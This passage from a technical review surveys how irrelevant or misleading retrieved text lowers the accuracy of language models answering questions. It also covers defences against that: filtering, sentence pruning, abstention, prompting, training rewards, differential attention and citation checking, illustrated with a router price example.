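The drop in accuracy depends heavily on how researchers choose the distractors. *Breaking Focus* (2025) used an automated search to find irrelevant additions that made models fail, and these additions cut the performance of leading models by about 45% on average. Because the search keeps text that causes errors, this figure shows how badly a model can fail but is weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary pages. *MUDDLE* took its distractors from a search for similar documents, and its largest loss was about 6 points. NoisyBench falls between these designs because a language model wrote each of its hard distractors for a particular question.

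Larger models generally resist distractors better, but size doesn't explain all the differences between models. In the test of company facts, GPT-5 mini lost far fewer right answers than Llama 3.1 70B, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than both on founding years. Training and reasoning before answering probably matter too, but these comparisons don't separate their effects from the effect of size.

Multiple-choice questions can make distractors look more harmful by offering the distractor's answer as an option. When Wu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B three related passages and one supporting passage, it switched to the wrong answer in 42.4% of multiple-choice questions but only 14.1% of free-response questions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 5.5% and 2.7%.

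Wrong answer options can lower accuracy even without a distracting passage. In *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), adding a second wrong option lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B on medical exam questions by 7 points, and adding a third lowered it by another 4. A shopper who asks what a router costs doesn't give the model a list of prices to choose from, but the page may in effect supply one.

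A model's existing knowledge also affects its accuracy. Gu and colleagues gave their small models passages containing the answers to SQuAD questions. One model with 1.9 billion parameters got 74.0% right when its training data had also contained the answer and 68.0% when it hadn't. Knowledge from training can therefore help a model read a passage correctly, so tests built on well-known facts may underestimate how often it would misread a value it hadn't seen in training, such as a price.

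In tests without a gold passage, the model can only check the distractor against its memory, which is harder than when the right price is on the page. *MUDDLE* is closer to the shop page because the source document is always in the context, but its distractors are separate documents that the researchers checked to make sure they didn't contain the answer. Only Chroma included an outdated answer to the same question, and the words "but not anymore" label it more clearly than a flattened page labels the $249.

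## Filtering distractors out before the model answers

Many systems try to delete distractors before the model answers, so that it can't copy the extender's $89. But the filter might delete the current price instead, leaving the model with only wrong prices to choose from.

### Where a system can remove text

*Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order in a RAG system as retrieve, rerank, prune and generate. A system can also drop whole passages after reranking, or remove regions such as advertisements from a web page before converting it to text.

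| Stage | What goes in | What decides | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The question and the whole collection | Shared words, or similarity between the question and each passage | The later stages never see the router's page |
| Reranking | Perhaps 50 retrieved passages | A model that reads the question and a passage together | The router's page falls below the cut-off, often fifth place |
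| Deleting passages | The passages that remain | Whether a passage's score passes a threshold | The router's page disappears, perhaps with every other passage |
| Pruning sentences | The sentences in each passage | How useful each sentence seems for the question | The price disappears, or loses the words that identify it |
| Removing page regions | The HTML of one page | Tags, class names and position | The current price disappears with a promotional box |

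Retrieval is fast because the system can process the passages before anyone asks a question. A reranker is slower because it has to process each passage again alongside the question. It puts the passages in a better order, but that may not be enough. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes cases where the relevant passages came first and the model still answered wrongly because distracting passages remained in the set.

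On the router page, a rule that deletes every block with the class "promo" would remove the extender's $89 and keep both of the router's prices. If another shop put its current price in a "promo" block, the same rule would delete the $199 and keep the $249.

### When a filter pays

Suppose a filter removes 90% of hard distractors but also removes 5% of gold passages. If the model can't know the price without the gold passage, then

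accuracy with the filter = 0.95 × accuracy when the gold passage survives

The table applies this to two invented assistants.

| | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy when the gold passage survives | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily distracted model | 70% | 85% | 80.8% |
| Resistant model | 94% | 97% | 92.2% |

The filter helps the first assistant and harms the second. To break even, it would have to raise the first assistant's accuracy from 70% to 73.7% when it keeps the gold passage, and the second's from 94% to 98.9%. It cannot help a model that is already right more than 95% of the time, even if that model answers every question correctly when the filter keeps the gold passage.

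A refusal does less harm than a wrong price, so the filter's value depends on how well the model abstains when the gold passage is missing, as well as on accuracy. Suppose all of the resistant model's errors are wrong prices, so it gives 6 per 100 questions without the filter. With the filter, it gives about 2.9 on questions where the gold passage survives, plus any it gives on the 5 where the passage is gone. If it abstains on four of those five, the total is 3.9, and the filter has reduced wrong prices while lowering accuracy. If it names a price on all five, the total is 7.9, which is higher than without the filter.

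A filter that removes 90% of hard distractors also leaves some behind in most contexts that contain many of them. If it catches each one independently, it removes all of them 73% of the time when there are three, but only 35% of the time when there are ten. In practice, it probably misses the ones that most resemble the gold passage.

### Fewer distractors or just less text

Filtering also shortens the context, which can improve accuracy by itself. Gao and colleagues tried to separate this effect from that of removing distractors, testing Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of questions. They removed only the hard distractors from a context of 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages, and only the random passages from a context with the opposite mix. Both contexts started at about 131,000 tokens.

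Removing hard distractors raised accuracy by nearly the same amount as removing the other kind until the context was down to 47,000 tokens. The results differed only in the last step, to 27,000 tokens. By then, hard distractors made up 3% of the context they had been removed from and 97% of the other context, and the models did consistently better with fewer hard distractors.

In another experiment, the team removed both kinds of distractor in proportion, so that hard distractors stayed at 20%, 50% or 80% of the total. Accuracy rose as the context shrank, and the share of hard distractors made little difference. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by shortening the context, and that removing hard distractors brings a clear extra benefit only when almost none remain.

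The experiments don't show how few hard distractors must remain before accuracy starts to recover. At 47,000 tokens, the first context still had about 21,000 tokens of them, or roughly 165 passages of typical length. The last step left about six passages. The threshold could be anywhere between those two numbers, and an ordinary shop assistant might receive only five or ten passages in total.

The same paper's tests at fixed lengths suggest how much each change contributes. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly, with random passages filling the rest of each context.

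| Context | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens, 80% hard distractors | 65.5 | 32.5 |
| 32,000 tokens, all hard distractors | 74.0 | 55.0 |
| 32,000 tokens, 3% hard distractors | 83.5 | 61.5 |

Filtering helps Qwen mainly by shortening the context, which accounts for 22.5 of the 29 points of improvement. For Llama, the shorter context accounts for 8.5 of 18 points, and removing nearly all the hard distractors accounts for slightly more.

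The attention-share formula can't easily explain why removing random passages helped so much. If these passages attract as little attention as filler, removing them should barely change the gold passage's share. The large gain fits the earlier evidence that a longer context also does harm in some other way.

Gao and colleagues advise developers to prioritize precision over recall. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the search finds. Fetching five passages instead of fifty usually raises precision and lowers recall. The advice is sensible when several passages contain the answer. But when only the router's own page has the current price, a search that misses that page fails, even if every other result is relevant.

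The evidence for this advice is also narrow, because the filtering experiments used two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested only question answering. Stronger models lose less accuracy to distractors, so a filter has less room to help them and its mistakes may do more harm.

### Distractors that pass a relevance filter

Most filters score relevance, which is a poor guide to whether a passage will mislead the model. Suppose a reranker scores the correct router's page at 0.93, an advertisement for a similar $209 router at 0.90, and a page about tomatoes at 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 removes the tomato page, which was unlikely to cause an error, and keeps the advertisement. A threshold of 0.91 removes the advertisement but also removes the correct page whenever that page scores slightly lower.

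The advertisement scores well because it is about a router, gives a price, and shares many words with the question. *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) links rerankers' poor results to wrong passages that share many words with the question. This may help explain why reranking increased the distracting effect in the tests by Amiraz and colleagues.

A misleading passage can outrank the right one. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) wrote misleading passages and used a reranker to sort them together with the real search results. The table shows the average position out of 24, where 1 is the top.

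| Passage | Medical questions | Astronomy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Wrong answer in place of the right one | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Right answer, denied | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Similar statement about something else | 3.5 | 9.6 |

A filter that kept only the three top-ranked passages would, on average, keep the denial and drop the gold passage. The misleading passages match the question unusually well because a language model wrote them by altering a sentence that answered it, but last month's copy of the router page would match the question just as well.

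An alternative is to score a passage by whether it leads a model to the right answer. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, rewrote each training question in several ways, many of which included a false belief. One version asks who painted "Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa". A large model then answered every version using the same passage, and the passage's score was

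score = versions answered correctly / versions asked

A passage that produced the right answer to eight out of ten versions of a question would score 0.8. A smaller model learned to predict these scores, so the system doesn't have to run all the versions for each new question. The paper reports higher accuracy than ordinary rerankers on misleading questions. For prices, the smaller model would have to learn to recognize good evidence in general, because the right answers keep changing.

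Relevance judgments still help somewhat. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), models assessed each document before answering. When the distractors came from other questions, the assessment raised the share of useful documents from under half to about three-quarters. Passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer were harder to separate from useful ones, but the assessment improved the answers there too. Averaging three quality judgments of each document was not reliably better than using one.

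### An early filter based on entailment

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that checked whether a retrieved passage supported the model's answer. Llama-2-13B answered each question twice, first with the passage and then from memory. A much smaller model, with 407 million parameters, estimated the probability that the first answer followed from the passage. The system kept that answer if the probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise used the one from memory.

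In one example, the question was who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The search returned a passage about an actor named Jason who had played a character called Cooper. The name and profession make the passage relevant, but it doesn't support the right answer, Steve Burton, so the filter should reject it.

In tests on five sets of questions, random passages lowered the unfiltered model's accuracy by more than 10 points on average, and the filter prevented much of that loss. With the top result from Google, the filtered system never did worse than the model answering from memory. But where search results had improved the answers, the filter reduced the improvement by rejecting useful passages.

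Yoran and colleagues examined up to 25 of these mistakes in each set they analysed. In about half, the passage entailed the answer and the small model had misclassified it. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was right but the passage didn't fully establish it, perhaps because the answering model had combined the passage with information from its training.

A shop would have to replace the answer from memory with a refusal. Even then, the filter might accept $249 from a flattened page.

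### Pruning sentences

Newer filters often keep a passage but remove the sentences that don't help. Provence reads the question and a passage together and gives each token a probability of being useful. It keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens pass a threshold. To create the training data, Chirkova and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions from a passage and cite the sentences it used. Provence learned to keep those sentences. It can also rerank passages in the same step, so the pruning adds almost no computation.

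In one example, the question is what goes on the bottom of a shepherd's pie. Provence kept the sentence with the answer and removed sentences about a vegetarian version, a similar dish from Quebec, and Cumberland pie. A successful filter would likewise remove the prices of similar routers.

The table shows answer quality before and after pruning, as scored by another language model, with Llama-2-7B giving the answers.

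| Question set | Full text | Pruned text | Text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.8 | 72.4 | 62% |
| PopQA | 57.8 | 59.3 | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 57.0 | 56.7 | 66% |
| Biomedical research | 80.7 | 80.6 | 49% |
| TyDi QA | 73.9 | 70.5 | 63% |
| Course syllabuses | 52.9 | 49.8 | 61% |

Removing more than half of the text usually changed the score very little, so pruning made answers cheaper and faster but corrected few errors overall. The largest losses were about 3 points, on two datasets. Some of that may be chance, since a stricter setting removed more text from both datasets and scored better.

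Syllabuses contain short facts such as dates and room numbers, so they are probably the closest of these to a shop page. A flattened shop page may be harder still, because it has hardly any sentences. Software that splits text at full stops could treat the router's name, both its prices and the extender's $89 as one sentence. Provence would then have to keep or delete all of it. Provence also missed the relevant sentence more often when that sentence came first or last in a passage, and shops usually put the price near the top.

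*XProvence* (Mohamed, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more than 100 languages, but its results on shopping questions are as uncertain as its predecessor's. On two sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, it removed 40% to 60% of the text without lowering scores. It removed less on a set of questions about products sold online, where every context already contained relevant text. That was also the only set on which it did not beat an older method that scores each sentence separately.

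Other recent pruners consider what a sentence adds to the rest. Suppose one sentence says that the home router is model R7 and another says that model R7 costs $199. Neither gives the router's price alone, so a filter that judges them separately might drop both. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who cooperate:

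Shapley value of a sentence = average improvement when it joins the others, over every possible order

If the answer is worth 1 and needs both sentences, whichever is added second contributes the full 1. Each sentence is second in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. The method also handles repetition. If a page states the current price twice, deleting either copy alone loses nothing, so a filter that tests one deletion at a time could score both at zero. With Shapley values, each copy still gets 0.5.

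The program samples about 50 orders, because trying them all would take too long, and uses a small trained model to estimate the value of each group of sentences. Chen and colleagues present the method as a feasibility study. When they hid one fact in a long text, a plain keyword search found the fact more reliably than their method did, because the sentence stating it usually contained words from the question. So keyword search may be the better first filter for a simple price lookup.

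Pruners are also becoming more efficient. *EnComp* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2026) matched the accuracy of the strongest method it was compared with, using 3.7 times less memory and about a third of the time.

### Filtering in order to abstain

Sieve and Sage uses a filter to decide whether the model should answer. The Sieve, a classifier with 149 million parameters, reads the question and five retrieved documents. If it classifies the documents as a mix of good and misleading evidence, the system abstains immediately. Otherwise, it passes them to the Sage, a model with 8 billion parameters that either answers or reports that the evidence is missing.

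Won and colleagues tested the system on 491 medical questions. Compared with an earlier model trained to abstain, it cut wrong answers from 319 to 140 and raised correct abstentions from 108 to 289. It also took about 35% less time, because the larger model didn't run on the sets the Sieve rejected.

The new system did worse on the 116 questions whose documents supported an answer and contained no misleading evidence. It answered 86.2% of them, down from 91.4%, and 46.0% of those answers were right, down from 50.9%, so it gave about 46 right answers instead of 54. Preventing 179 wrong answers is well worth losing eight right ones, but the system should have declined three-quarters of the questions in this test. A shop whose pages nearly always show the price would prevent far fewer errors for each right answer it lost.

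Because the Sieve takes little compute, the system can also use it to look for the misleading document. The system removes each of the five documents in turn, checks the remaining four, and gives the Sage a set that passes the check. On 113 general questions where the Sieve had detected a problem, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%. If two of the five documents gave the router's old price, removing one at a time would still leave the other.

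Most of the misleading documents in these tests were artificial. The system was also less accurate when the number of documents differed from its training. Won and colleagues trained it on sets of five, and when they gave it three or seven, its overall accuracy on the general questions fell from about 80% to 67%.

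## Prompts and training that make models ignore distractors

A filter can delete the current price by mistake. Other methods leave the text unchanged and try to make the model less likely to use the wrong part of it. Some change only the prompt, while others change the model's training or design.

### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text

The simplest method, adding a sentence that tells the model to ignore irrelevant information, has helped some models more than others. Shi and colleagues found that it raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on word problems by about five points. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) tried a similar instruction with Llama 2 70B on the same problems and found no consistent improvement.

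More elaborate prompts haven't clearly helped newer models. Lee and colleagues tested a prompt designed to help a model find and reason over the relevant documents in a large context. It changed Qwen3-30B's average score on NoisyBench by less than one point, whichever kind of distractor they added. They also tried three methods that repeatedly refine the prompt or build up notes for the model, and these helped little. These methods use a language model to make the refinements, so distractors can mislead it too, and it sometimes discarded information the task required.

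"Irrelevant" is also the wrong word for an old price. The router's old price of $249 is relevant to a question about what the router costs, but it isn't the answer. A shop could ask specifically for the current price, not a list price or another product's price. That would help only if the page still shows which price is which.

### Having the model rewrite the context

Weston and Sukhbaatar got better results by splitting the task into two steps. First, the model copies from the prompt only the question and the parts useful for answering it. Then it answers from the rewritten text alone. They call this System 2 Attention, after psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking.

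In one example, Megan has 5 pieces of candy. Mary has three times as many and then adds 10 more, so she has 25. The problem also includes the irrelevant detail that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama 2 70B used the 1,000 in an equation and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem first, it left out the sentence about Max and answered 25.

Rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, and by about 12 points when the sentence was on a random topic. It helped more with trivia questions in which the user had suggested or rejected an answer, raising accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model reached when the user gave no opinion.

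The gain on the trivia questions depended partly on removing the original text. When the model could see both the original and the rewritten text, accuracy was 74.5%. But keeping only the rewritten text has the same risk as a filter, because if the first step drops the $199, the second can't recover it. Rewriting could also make a flattened page worse, because a model that guesses wrongly and writes "The router costs $249" turns an unlabelled number into a clear false statement.

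The method also takes more computation, since the model may have to copy out a long passage before it answers. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes failed to copy the whole passage, though they didn't measure how often.

All these results come from one 2023 model. Newer models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 solve this kind of word problem with high accuracy, so rewriting can't help them much on it. The closest newer result is the small gain that Du and colleagues got by having GPT-4o repeat the relevant evidence first.

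### Having the model take notes on each passage

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, had the model write a short note on each retrieved document before answering. The notes lead to one of three outcomes:

- If a document answers the question, the model uses that answer.
- If the documents only give useful background, the model combines it with what it remembers.
- If the documents are irrelevant and the model doesn't know the answer, it replies "unknown".

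In the router example, a note that a page describes last year's version might keep the model from using that page's price. A note about the correct page is less likely to help, because $199, $249 and $89 all appear on it.

GPT-4 wrote notes for 10,000 questions, and the team trained Llama 2 7B to write similar notes. The table compares this model with one trained on the same questions without notes. It shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer, averaged over three question sets.

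| Share of documents that are irrelevant | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.9 | 67.7 |
| 20% | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| 80% | 54.5 | 57.7 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 47.7 |

Notes helped most when every document was irrelevant. The right answers in that case must have come mainly from the model's memory, which can't supply a shop's current price. When at least one document was useful, the gain was only about two or three points. GPT-4, which the team prompted to take notes but didn't train, improved from 63.1% to 65.7%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached 64.4%.

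The team also asked about events too recent for Llama 2 to have learned about in training. The share of these questions the model declined rose from 6.1% to 15.0%. It still answered the other 85%, usually wrongly, and the share of questions it got exactly right fell from 15.6% to 13.7%.

Taking notes increased the average time per answer from 0.6 to 12 seconds. To avoid the delay, Yu and colleagues trained another version with notes half the time and without them the other half. When it answered without notes, this version was as fast as the ordinary model and kept most of the improvement.

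Newer results are mixed. *Single Pass* (2026) found that assessing each document first improved answers. But reasoning models often examine the passages at length without being asked, and Lee and colleagues found that this extra reasoning didn't protect them from distractors that resembled the question.

### What models learn from mixed contexts

Training can teach a model to ignore distractors without special instructions. Each training example has a question, a context and a target answer. For the router, the context might contain the router's page, a page about last year's version and an article about tomatoes, and the target answer would be $199.

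*OpenDecoder* (2026) builds such contexts from search results. It keeps the top half and replaces the rest with lower-ranked results and documents from elsewhere in the collection. It can also shuffle the documents so the model doesn't learn to expect the answer near the beginning.

The mixture matters because a model can learn a shortcut if all its training examples are alike. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 questions and can answer 600 of them from memory. The table shows how many it would get right with each of three strategies. A clean context contains only the gold passage, and a distracting one contains only distractors.

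| Strategy | All clean | All distracting | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copy from the context | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Always answer from memory | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Copy if the answer is there, otherwise use memory | 1,000 | 600 | 800 |

Training has to mix clean and distracting contexts to reward a model for checking whether the context contains the answer. If every context is clean, a model that always copies from the context scores just as well, and if every context is distracting, so does a model that always ignores it. A shop would want its assistant to decline when the answer is missing rather than answer from memory, but it would need the same mixture for the same reason.

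Even this mixture wouldn't teach a model to choose between $199 and $249, because none of its contexts contains both a right answer and a wrong one. Training also needs examples that contain both the gold passage and hard distractors.

Training a model to ignore distractors risks teaching it to ignore useful text too. When the passages contained the answer, the model that Amiraz and colleagues trained on highly distracting passages was slightly less accurate than one trained on ordinary search results.

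In 2023, Yoran and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages. About 1,000 examples were enough to make the model resist irrelevant passages while still using relevant ones.

### Yandex's training on irrelevant documents

Yandex's technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that learned to rely too heavily on its context. Natural documents long enough for long-context training are scarce, so the developers generated questions about long documents. At first, every question had an answer in the documents. Training on these questions raised scores on standard long-context tests, so the tests did not reveal the problem.

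In a separate test, the developers took factual questions and retrieved related documents that didn't contain the answers. The model answered each question with and without the documents. The documents lowered its scores by 30% to 40% in relative terms. After the developers added questions with irrelevant documents to the training data, the drop was only 10%. A model that scored 70% without documents would therefore score between 42% and 49% with them before the extra training, and 63% after it.

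The test may exaggerate the original problem. Each prompt began with four solved examples, and in the version with documents, the documents always contained the answers to those examples. This encouraged the model to look for an answer in the documents. The test also can't detect the opposite error of ignoring useful documents, because a model that ignored every document would show no fall.

The developers also wrote training texts that present a fact alongside details that could be mistaken for it. One lists events in 1698, 1700, 1712 and 1721 that people sometimes confuse with the founding of Saint Petersburg, then gives the right year, 1703. This resembles a page that shows several prices and clearly labels the current one. The report's comparison of training texts doesn't include this kind, so its effect is unknown.

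In another case, training itself caused wrong-value errors. Many of the generated training answers about someone's age also gave the person's dates of birth and death. If the prompt then included an example such as "Pushkin was born in 1799", the model answered "1814" when asked how old Lermontov was, giving his year of birth instead of his age. Without the example, it gave the correct age, "26 years (1814–1841)". After training on more varied wordings of the questions and answers, the model no longer made this mistake in the cases tested. A shop that trains its assistant on answers like "$199 (was $249)" might create a similar problem.

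### Rewarding the right passage

Lee and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same data. Some examples contain only a question, while others add a helpful hint, a distractor or both. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate a supplied answer, while reinforcement learning rewards answers the model writes itself.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The team's Rationale-Aware Reward, or RARE, also depends on whether the model found the right information. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases what it considers helpful between two special tags. A second model compares this text with the helpful passage and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The table applies both rewards to four invented attempts at the router question.

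| Text marked as helpful | Final answer | Outcome reward | Passage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router now costs $199. | $199 | 1 | 1 |
| The extender costs $89. | $199 | 1 | 0 |
| The router now costs $199. | $160 | 0 | 1 |
| The extender costs $89. | $89 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome reward gives the first two attempts the same score, although the second reached the right price by luck or from memory. Adding the passage reward raises the first attempt's score above the second's and gives the third some credit for finding the price before miscalculating.

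The next table gives Qwen3-30B's average NoisyBench scores, which are harmonic means as before.

| Method | Random document | Random conversation | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.5 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
| Prompting only | 45.6 | 48.6 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.1 | 34.6 | 27.5 |
| Outcome reward | 46.2 | 50.3 | 42.3 |
| Outcome and passage rewards | 47.6 | 50.5 | 44.4 |

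(The 41.6 for the untrained model is higher than the 35.0 in the paper's main results, possibly because the two tests used different versions of Qwen3-30B.)

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average NoisyBench score by 13 to 15 points. On MuSiQue with hard distractors, the score fell from 46.5 to 22.9. Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages skills a model already has. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yoran and colleagues' success, because they trained an older model only for question answering. NoisyBench also tests mathematics, tool use and other skills that a modern reasoning model could lose.

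The passage reward did best in every setting, but it beat the outcome reward by only 0.2 to 2.1 points. With hard distractors, it raised the untrained model's scores on two sets of document questions by about five points each. It didn't help with the customer-service tasks for a shop, where the score was 21.9 before training and 21.3 after.

The two smaller models mostly gained more, but one published figure is wrong. The paper gives Qwen3-4B an average of 55.5 with random documents after training with both rewards, while the eleven scores used for that average have a harmonic mean of about 44.6. The untrained model scored 35.7, so the gain is about 25%, not the published 55%.

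Using this reward for prices would require precise labels. If the "helpful passage" covered the router's whole page, the model could mark the $249 line as helpful and still earn the reward.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

Some researchers have changed the attention mechanism itself. Blocking a few attention heads can be done to a finished model, but *Differential Transformer* (2024) describes a design that its developers trained from scratch. Each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

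final weights = first softmax − λ × second softmax

The model learns λ, which controls how much to subtract. If both sets give weight to the same unhelpful text, the subtraction removes most of that weight, much as noise-cancelling headphones reduce noise. Here is an invented example for the router page, with λ = 0.5.

| Text | First set | Second set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $199 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
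| $249 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| Everything else | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.050 |

The subtraction removes nearly all the weight on the rest of the page but leaves most of the weight on $249. Removing that too would require the second set to put much more weight on $249 than on $199. The design can therefore suppress background text fairly easily, but it can suppress a hard distractor only if the model has learned which price to reject.

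The developers tested models with 3 billion parameters on texts that assigned "magic numbers" to cities. When the text listed six cities and the question asked about two of them, the new design answered correctly 85% of the time, compared with 55% for an ordinary transformer. The other cities' numbers are hard distractors, much like the extender's $89. The new design was also 7 to 11 points more accurate on three sets of questions about documents, though each test used only 100 questions.

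*Multi-Token Attention* (2025), by a different team, found a similar benefit in models with 880 million parameters. Differential attention raised accuracy from 31.9% to 60.0% when a context of about 4,000 tokens contained six numbers. The average score on nine general tests barely changed, from 43.7% to 43.9%.

That paper's own design did even better, with one version reaching 79.0% on the six numbers. Ordinary attention compares two tokens at a time, which makes it hard to find text that matches two cues at once. The new design combines the attention weights of neighbouring tokens and of different heads. This might help a model find the right price, which has to match both "router" and "now", but the paper didn't test that.

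Differential attention has been harder to use in large models. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) reports that the method needs considerably more computation and memory in practice. *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version could become unstable in large training runs. The first version rescales each attention head's output to a standard size, which can magnify the output about 90 times if the head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens. The second version drops the rescaling and generates text about as fast as an ordinary transformer. In January 2026, it was predicting training text better than an ordinary transformer, but the team had not yet tested it on long contexts.

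Motif Technologies has used differential attention in released models. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes a small model whose developers chose differential attention after comparing several designs. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a much larger one with 314 billion parameters. Its attention layers use 64 heads to find relevant text and only 16 to estimate what to subtract, which saves computation.

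In a comparison at about 10 billion parameters, Motif's design needed 9.2% less text than a standard alternative to reach the same training loss. Training loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, so this result isn't evidence that the model resists distractors. The finished Motif 3 did well on hallucination tests, but its developers had also trained it to abstain when appropriate, so the attention design may not be the reason.

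## Citations and checks on the extracted value

Neither filtering nor training prevents every wrong value, so a system also needs to check the answer before anyone relies on it. Checking is easier when the model links its answer to the source. The model can cite a page, or quote the words it relied on so that code can search for them. It can also point to one element of the page, or name a product and let code fill in the price.

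### Citations written by the model

Researchers usually score citations on recall and precision. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined both for a test called ALCE. A statement has a citation recall of 1 if its cited passages together support it, and 0 otherwise. A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone doesn't support the statement but the other cited passages together do.

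Suppose an assistant answers that the router costs $199 now, and cites the router's page and a buying guide that contains no prices. Recall is 1. Precision is 1 for the page and 0 for the guide, so the average precision is 0.5. If the assistant answers $249 and cites a page that labels $249 as the old price, both recall and precision are 0.

In 2023, ChatGPT scored about 73% on both citation recall and citation precision for one set of factual questions. On questions that needed long explanations, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reported an ALCE recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1% for Llama-3.1-70B. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to add citations to Llama's answers had lower recall (54.8%) but higher precision (65.9%).

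Newer models cite working, relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the models' statements. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations, then used a judge model to compare each statement with the page it cited. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each test.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
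|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

As the models searched more, a smaller share of their citations supported the facts. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

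The test is strict because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counts a fact as unsupported if the judge is uncertain. Other tests give different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one where accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search, and another where the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

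A price can be wrong even when it comes with a source link. Tripathi (2026), in *LLM grounding tutorial*, asked GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 for the prices of 15 products at American shops. Each model got two exactly right from memory. They did better with web search, but every run still included wrong prices, each with a source link. Tripathi wrote the tutorial for Apify, which sells tools for collecting web data.

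### Quotations that code can check

If the model quotes the words that support its answer, a program can search for them in the source, but exact matching rejects many harmless quotations. *VetScore* (2026) tested this on answers to veterinary questions. Only 80% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the source exactly, but 95% matched when small differences were allowed, mainly because the model often shortened passages with an ellipsis. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched exactly 93% of the time and Mistral Small 4 only 42%. Most of the mismatches were formatting differences or fair paraphrases, but over 14% of Mistral's quotations were at least partly made up.

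Quotes from tables are also harder to check. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) used approximate matching to check passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had quoted from papers. The check flagged 7.74% of them, but only 1.44% when passages about tables and figures were left out. Many shops put prices in tables, so a similar check could raise false alarms on their pages.

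Approximate matching is risky for numbers. "The router costs $199" and "The router costs $249" share 19 of their 21 characters in the same order, so they are about 90% similar. A check that accepts anything above 80%, as the climate study's did, would count them as a match. A safer rule is to allow small differences in the words but none in the digits.

An accurate quotation may still fail to support the answer. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined medical claims whose quotations had passed a word-for-word check. By a strict standard, the quotations supported 79% of GPT-5 mini's claims, 62% of GPT-5.4 mini's and 36% of GPT-4.1 mini's. By a lenient standard, they supported 87% to nearly 100%. "Wi-Fi extender $89" is an accurate quotation from the router page, but it doesn't support a claim about the router.

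### Pointers to a part of the page

A model can also give the location of the supporting text and let software copy it. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for this feature of its Claude models, describes three kinds of location. For plain text, the software splits the document into sentences and returns the character positions of the cited text. For PDFs, it returns page numbers. For documents that developers have divided into their own blocks, it returns block numbers.

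With Anthropic's citations feature, the software takes the cited text directly from the document, so the model can't misquote it. Anthropic also states that the citations never point outside the supplied documents, and that in its own tests the feature had higher recall and precision than asking for citations in the prompt.

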